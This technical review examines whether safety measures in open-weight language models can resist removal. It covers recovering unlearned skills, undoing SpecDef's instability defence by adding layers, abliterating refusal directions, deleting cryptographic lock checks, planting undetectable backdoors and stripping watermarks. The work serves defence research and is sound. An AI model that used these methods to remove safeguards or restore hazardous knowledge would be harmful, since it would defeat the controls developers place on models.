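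The protection is still slight in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that the largest model was trained on. The measure also depends on how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which may improve partly because the model picks up their style. On medical questions, the DETER models kept an advantage over the models with document filtering throughout a longer attack, but by the end they were no better than the models with token filtering.

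### Unlearning after training

Unlearning remains attractive because most developers who find a dangerous ability will already have a finished model. Proud and Fram tested several unlearning methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but none both removed an ability selectively and kept it from coming back. They used harmless stand-ins, such as geography and the programming language Perl.

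One problem was that asking a question in a different form could still recover a removed fact. Researchers used RMU to remove geographical facts in 24 ways. After the deepest edits, the true answer was the most likely completion for only 47% to 60% of the questions. But when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate, such as whether Toronto is the capital of Canada, the true answer got the highest probability of "Yes" every time. All 24 edits also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

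The same test worked on models trained to refuse geography questions and to give false answers if someone removed the refusals. A much smaller model suggested candidate answers, and when the right one was among them, the trained models identified it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. An attacker would have gained nothing, because the small model's most common suggestion was right slightly more often overall. The method would matter more for knowledge that a small model can't guess.

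Skills behaved differently from facts. In one run, Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B to remove its ability to write Perl. The model's success rate fell slowly from 94% for more than 300 steps, then dropped from 45% to 11% within six. RepNoise caused an even more sudden drop. In all eight runs, much of the remaining skill disappeared in a single step, and further training then damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, which the researchers wanted to keep. This leaves a developer very little room to stop training after the model loses Perl but before it loses Bash.

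Editing only one layer made the decline gradual, and in all five runs the researchers could stop after removing enough of the Perl skill and before doing much other damage. But training on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill in all five models.

Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling can also speed up this kind of recovery. They made a small language model forget how to recognise certain categories of news, then rescaled its attention weights without changing its outputs. In the one run they compared, relearning took 25 steps instead of 280.

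### Edits that disappear when the model is saved

Unlearning that changes the weights only slightly can also be lost before release, when the model is saved. Developers usually keep weights in a precise format during training and save them in a coarser one called bf16, which can represent fewer values. Near 0.0123, these values are about 0.00006 apart, so if unlearning moves a weight from one of them by 0.00001, saving the model rounds it back. In general, a change of less than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size has no effect on the saved file.

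Proud and Fram saw this in two early Perl experiments. The saved copies had lost between a seventh and a half as much Perl skill as the versions still in training, measured by the probability the models assigned to correct Perl programs. A developer who tests only the version in training could therefore release a model that has forgotten much less than the one tested.

Rounding can erase an attacker's changes too. After the gentlest fine-tuning on eight examples, the lower-precision copy lost 82% of the recovered Perl skill. This isn't a reliable defence, because an attacker who took larger steps kept nearly all of it. The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to behaviour. In another test, rounding erased about 40% of the changes from fine-tuning that removed refusals, but the models' behaviour hardly changed. The safest course is to test the exact file that people will download,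 in the format they will run it in.

A natural response to these problems is to find the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and edit only those. Proud and Fram tried four such methods, and none clearly beat edits that made no attempt to locate the knowledge. One of the four lowered accuracy on questions about film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage knowledge of other films. Their experiments leave open whether larger models would behave the same way, and whether unlearning works better on dangerous tasks that require many steps in sequence.

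### Gradient sealing

Li, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) observe in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* that most unlearning suppresses a model's current answers but leaves it able to learn them again. They try to prevent an attacker from reteaching the model those answers by making the relevant parts of the network respond less to training.

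Many language models contain units that apply a smooth function φ, called SiLU, to their input u. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights leading into such a unit is proportional to the slope φ′(u). The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.03 at u = −5 and about −0.0004 at u = −10. If an example makes u very negative, training on it hardly changes those weights.

To find the right units, the researchers briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on text about the forbidden subject and record where u rises most. They then go back to the original model and train it to reduce

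L = L_suppress + λ_s × average of max(0, u − τ)² + λ_r L_retain

The middle term penalises the chosen units whenever u is above a negative threshold τ. L_suppress is low when the model is unlikely to give the forbidden answers, and L_retain is low when the model still does well on ordinary text.

The researchers compared their method with eight others. The tests covered hazardous knowledge that the model already had and facts, new to the model, about invented authors. In one version of the authors test, the defender trained on the attacker's exact data, and in the other on different facts about the same authors. The table shows what percentage of the forbidden material each model could produce partway through the attack. Scores for the two subjects aren't comparable.

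| Test | Undefended | Best rival method | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions | 65.4 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Cybersecurity questions | 43.8 | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| Authors, same data, Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 48.1 | 45.1 |
| Authors, different data, Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Authors, different data, Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

Li and colleagues' method came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons on their own test, but its lead was usually small, and each figure comes from a single run. On the largest Qwen model, it gave no protection unless the defender had the attacker's data, which a developer would not have in practice. Even when the defender had that data, the model reached a score of 96% at some point in the attack while keeping at least 90% of its general ability.

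The figures for hazardous knowledge look much better, but the attack lasted only 150 updates and was probably too weak to reveal differences between the methods. RMU was the best competing method on the biosecurity questions, at 34.8%, yet in the TAR study the average fine-tuning attack brought an RMU model back to 64.9% on similar questions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but a test that RMU withstands can't show that gradient sealing would withstand a determined attacker.

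The units are also far from sealed. In Qwen3.5-2B, the method reduced the average size of the slope by only 24% on the forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text. An attack of ten passes through the data partly reversed the change. The method's lead over a rival, NPO+SAM, shrank from 0.39 percentage points halfway through the attack to 0.16 at the end.

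## Could a check ever be impossible to remove?

Strictly speaking, no check can be impossible to remove, because someone who can afford to train an equally capable model from scratch can leave the check out. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes such people from its analysis, along with people who can copy a model by training another one on its answers. For everyone else, the question is whether a developer can make removal cost nearly as much as building a new model.

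Showing that a check is impossible to remove would take a proof, because tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of. Researchers have proved several relevant results, some about training and some about cryptography. But each proof makes assumptions about what the attacker knows or can do, and these often fail when the model's weights are open.

### Making training unstable

The curvature of a loss is the rate at which its slope, or gradient, changes as the weights move. If the curvature is high, a step that looks right at the starting point goes too far and the loss rises. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature C, each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by

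1 − ηC

so training settles down only if η is below 2/C.

A developer can change the curvature of the loss without changing what the model does. For example, if a model with two weights, a and b, outputs abx and its loss is half the squared error, the curvature in b at x = 1 is a². A model with a = b = 1 computes the same function as one with a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the curvature in b is 1 in the first and 100 in the second. If an attacker trains b with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error by 0.9 in the first model and by 1 − 10 = −9 in the second, where the error therefore grows ninefold in size.

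The attacker can lower the learning rate to 0.01, which is ideal for b. But the same rate usually applies to the whole network, and the error in a weight with curvature 1 would then shrink by only 1% per step. If the curvature is high enough, the only stable learning rates are so small that training has no effect. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn at rates below about one millionth.

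The SpecDef method does this to real networks. Each of the simple grids that add up to a layer's weights amplifies one input direction by an amount called its strength. SpecDef multiplies the greatest strengths in a few layers by a large number α, and inserts a new layer after each that divides the same directions by α. With α = 10,000, a strength of 3 becomes 30,000 and the new layer brings it back to 3. Even with α at one billion, the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one point.

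The researchers tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning restored its accuracy to 60% within about 120 steps at all five learning rates. With α = 10,000 in five layers, every run became unstable almost at once, and accuracy stayed near 20%. Ten earlier defences, including TAR and RepNoise, each failed at one or more of the learning rates. Fine-tuning on harmful requests was harder to stop. Some runs still succeeded at most of the learning rates with α = 10,000, and every run broke down only when α was one million.

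Moderate values of α can help the attacker. Rosati and colleagues found that such values sometimes sped up training, as rescaling did for the filtered models in Rosati's later study. SpecDef works only when α is large enough to make training collapse.

It also has weaknesses. It blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that many people download open models to do. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who recognises the inserted layers can recover the original grid by multiplying each one by its neighbour. It probably does nothing against abliteration, because it leaves most of the model's activations unchanged, so an attacker can still estimate the refusal direction and remove it.

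### The limit theorem

A more sophisticated version of SpecDef might hide the compensating layers so that an attacker could not simply merge them. Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker could still bypass this defence.

They begin with what determines the speed of training. For bowl-shaped losses, the best method that uses only slopes is sure to finish in about

D × √(2C/e)

steps, where D is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, C is the greatest curvature and e is the error that the attacker will accept. A developer could try to increase D, but a pretrained model usually starts close to whatever an attacker wants to teach it. A developer could also look for a trap, a point from which small steps lead only uphill. Such points are rare in large networks, and finding one takes too much computing. That leaves the curvature.

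The first theorem applies when the inputs are bounded and the components other than the weight matrices can amplify a signal only by a limited amount. Under these conditions, any method that can raise curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same must change how strongly the weight matrices amplify signals. SpecDef is one such method.

The second theorem shows how an attacker can undo any of them by adding layers. The attacker replaces one layer of strength M with k layers of strength M^(1/k). For instance, three layers of strength 100 can replace one layer of strength one million. In a network of n layers, this takes at most (k − 1)n extra layers. The model's size therefore grows in proportion to k, while the greatest layer strength falls to its k-th root.

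To check this, Rosati and colleagues protected a single layer of the Llama model and then attacked it. The table shows how many training steps it took to recover 60% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Recovery took 30 to 80 steps for the unprotected model.

| Layers the attacker added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1 | 130 | Failed | Failed |
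| 2 | 80 | 100 | Failed |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An attacker needs more computing resources when every layer is protected. The researchers protected every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model that had lost its refusals within ten steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Undoing the protection required a model about four times as large at α = 100,000 and ten times as large at α = 10 million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A tenfold increase in model size might deter a hobbyist but would hardly hinder a government.

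The defence also burdens honest users, who have to run a larger model for as long as they use it. Protecting every layer more than doubled the model's size, from 360 million to 876 million parameters. The attacker needs the larger model only during a short period of training and can then multiply the added layers back together, because consecutive layers with nothing between them are equivalent to a single grid of weights.

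Rosati and colleagues still see a use for defences that slow training down in preventing accidents, such as a company's routine fine-tuning weakening a model's refusals. They consider these defences unworkable against a determined attacker. The theorems don't cover defences that work in other ways, and the researchers suggest looking to cryptography for those.

### A signature check inside a network

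In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. If the scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message in any practical amount of time, however many signed messages they have seen.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, put such a check inside a neural network. They were studying a threat, a backdoor that lets whoever trained a network control its answers. Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm adds a second network beside the classifier, which treats some digits of each application as a message and others as a signature. It outputs s = 1 if the signature is valid and s = 0 if not. The combined network then computes

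output = (1 − s) × (classifier's answer) + s × (firm's chosen answer)

Ordinary neurons can check a signature, because the check is a fixed series of logical operations. A normal application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the bank won't notice anything odd when it tests the model's accuracy. But the firm can sell approvals by telling customers how to include a valid signature by adjusting unimportant digits, such as the last few of the loan amount.

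The researchers prove that, without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one application that the two versions of the classifier treat differently. Having all the weights doesn't help, nor does seeing other customers' doctored applications.

The same construction could serve as a lock if the network gave the classifier's real answer only when s = 1. The signature scheme would prevent anyone from opening this lock by guessing an input, but a thief with white-box access could find where the network uses s and fix its value at 1. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from a person reading the weights.

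Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a lock of this kind. A user submits a secret key along with a batch of images. The system turns part of the first image into a message, signs it with the user's key and checks the signature. The user gets the classifier's answers if the signature is valid; otherwise the system scrambles them by swapping the top class's score with that of another class. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes.

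| Images | Valid key | Invalid key |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 0.09% |

The lock doesn't reduce accuracy for authorised users, because the classifier is an ordinary one that hasn't been retrained. For the same reason, it wouldn't stop a thief with white-box access. The classifier computes its normal answer and the lock spoils it afterwards, so a thief who deletes the signature check has a perfect copy. LymphNode, the plug-in that adds noise to a finished network, has the same flaw.

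Ngo and colleagues also use the signature check for watermarking. With valid signatures, the network gives prearranged labels to 100 secret images. They prove that no change to the classifier can erase this watermark, since the check is separate from it, but the proof assumes that the check stays in place. All of their guarantees apply to people who can only send queries, and they leave white-box access to future work.

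### Networks that gradient descent can't change

The 2022 backdoor study also appears to offer a complete defence against fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into another of similar size, with one extra layer and exactly the same outputs, whose gradient is zero for every weight and every loss. Gradient descent therefore never changes the new network's weights.

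They do this by building error correction into the weights. A simple picture is three copies of a network that vote on each answer. Changing one weight affects only one copy, and the other two outvote it, so the gradient is zero.

The guarantee covers only gradient descent on the network as released, so it doesn't cover abliteration. In the voting example, an attacker could also delete two of the copies and train the third, or edit the same weight in all three. SpecDef makes training too unstable to work and this construction makes it impossible, but an attacker can get around either defence by rebuilding the network before training.

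### What obfuscation adds

These attacks all require the attacker to understand enough of the network to know what to cut. Obfuscation tries to prevent that by turning a program into another that does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is the form of program obfuscation with the firmest theory behind it. It means that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient method can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Cryptographers have candidate constructions, whose security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

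Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, apply obfuscation to neural networks. They convert a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. A firm might do this honestly to protect its trade secrets or training data. They prove that a dishonest firm could then plant a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect, even with all the weights. Only the key's owner can use the backdoor.

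Before this, the 2022 study had achieved white-box undetectability only for networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The backdoor was in the choice of those numbers, but a single doctored input was enough to reveal the key.

If a signature check and a classifier were parts of one obfuscated program, a thief would no longer see a separate piece to delete. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove without ruining the classifier, but they don't prove it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that their backdoor is hard to detect, which doesn't establish that it is hard to remove. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave open whether practical obfuscation methods could do the same. Even if they could, people would be able to run an obfuscated model but would struggle to study or adapt it,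 so it would lose much of the benefit of open weights.

### Undetectable doesn't mean unremovable

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents ways of removing backdoors without finding them. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them, and credits the comparison to Or Zamir.

The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 3 + 4 reliably, a user can pick a random number, say 8, and ask the program for three other results. The program should give 3 + 8 = 1, then 4 − 8 = 6, then 1 + 6 = 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 7. This works even if the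 program gets 3 + 4 itself wrong, because the method doesn't rely on that answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to some learning problems. If the true answers lie close to a linear function of the input, they query the suspect model at random points on a line through the input of interest, use those answers to work out the answer at that input, and take the median over many such lines. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to n. However, the method can magnify small errors in the suspect model by a factor roughly proportional to n.

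The researchers intend the method for an honest customer who wants to clean up a bought model, but a thief could also use it to remove a watermark. A watermark made of prearranged answers to secret images is mathematically a backdoor, so where the method works, it would erase the watermark without the thief knowing which images the owner had chosen.

The method doesn't work on a lock, because it requires a model that is right on nearly all typical inputs, and a locked network without its key is wrong on most of them. It doesn't work on refusals either, because a model refuses harmful requests openly and consistently, so sending it similar requests would just produce more refusals.

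Even for backdoors, the proofs apply only when the true answers follow a simple known pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the inputs are spread evenly over their range. No one has shown that image recognition or language tasks meet these conditions.

The same study also describes cases where removal saves little data compared with training a new model. If the true answers have no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help to predict the rest. The researchers show that any method that cleans such a model using a certain number of queries and examples could be replaced by training a new one on about as many examples. That limit applies to methods that only query the model, and someone who can read the weights might do better. However, the researchers report that Christiano and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for white-box access, using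 indistinguishability obfuscation. That result is the closest so far to a proof that someone who holds the weights can't remove a hidden behaviour, but it concerns specially constructed functions, not trained language models.

### A watermark with a proof

One provable defence does target open language models, but it watermarks their text and doesn't restrict their use. Most text watermarks change how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Anyone running an open model can replace that software, so the watermark has to be in the weights. In an early attempt, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained Llama 2 7B to produce watermarked text by itself, but further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the watermark.

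*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark placed in the biases of the last layer, which are fixed numbers added to the score of each possible token. The owner adds a small random number, Δ, to each bias and keeps the list of these numbers as a secret key. A token with Δ = 0.5 becomes up to 1.65 times as likely, and one with Δ = −0.5 becomes less likely. To test a text, the owner adds up the Δ of each distinct token in it. The total tends to be positive for text from the marked model and is close to zero on average for other text.

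The proof that nobody can remove the mark relies on geometry. The list of biases is a point in n-dimensional space, where n is the size of the vocabulary. Marking the model moves that point a distance of about ε√n in a random direction, where ε is the typical size of Δ. An attacker has to move it back but doesn't know the direction. With 50,000 tokens, a random step typically makes progress in the right direction of only about 0.4% of its length. Christ and colleagues prove that removal requires a move of about

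εn / √(log n)

Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 60 times as far as the owner moved the biases, and at that distance the model's text would be very poor.

The proof assumes that the attacker does not know the original biases and that, as far as the attacker can tell, they are equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked ones. Someone who has the unmarked model can copy its biases back. Many language models, including the Llama family, normally have no biases in the last layer, which is the same as having biases of zero. If a developer marked such a model in this way, an attacker could remove the mark by deleting the biases.

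The proof that the mark survives in the model's text also assumes that the attacker changes only those biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who removed the mark by changing other weights could use the result to work out how to change the biases, but they leave proving this to future work. They acknowledge that no watermark can withstand a strong enough attacker, citing a general result by Zhang and colleagues (2024).

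In tests on OPT-1.3B, an older open model, the owner could detect at least 80% of watermarked responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more. The researchers then attacked OPT-6.7B by adding further random noise to its biases. When this noise was as large as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. When it was twice as large, the owner could detect only about half of the responses at ε = 1, but the text scored zero out of 100 for quality, compared with 60 for the unmarked model. Random noise is a weak attack, and fine-tuning would be a more informative test.

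The mathematical guarantee is also weak for short texts. It puts the chance of missing a watermarked text at no more than

exp(−ε⁴T)

where T is the number of different tokens. For ε = 0.3 and T = 100, this is 44%. Most responses in the tests had fewer than 100 different tokens, so the good results there come from measurement more than from the theorem.

### Keeping some of the weights in protected hardware

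All of these schemes are vulnerable because the attacker can read and change every weight. A developer could instead release most of a model and keep the rest inside a tamper-resistant chip, which would run its part and return only the results. Rosati and colleagues mention hardware attestation, a related idea for future research in which a chip proves to an outside party which program it is running. They also suggest functional encryption, which would let someone compute one permitted function of encrypted data and learn nothing else. They don't develop or test either idea.

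The protection would depend heavily on which weights the chip holds. If it holds middle layers of a language model, the attacker still controls the residual stream on both sides, and could remove the refusal direction from the chip's output before passing it to the next layer. If the chip holds the last layers, the attacker could remove the direction from its input. They could also record many inputs and outputs and train a replacement for the layers on the chip, which might cost far less than training a whole model.

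Putting the entire model on the chip would close these gaps for as long as the chip resisted attack. But people would then need the developer's permission to inspect or adapt the model, so it would not be an open-weight model. The developer could get much the same protection by running the model on its own servers.
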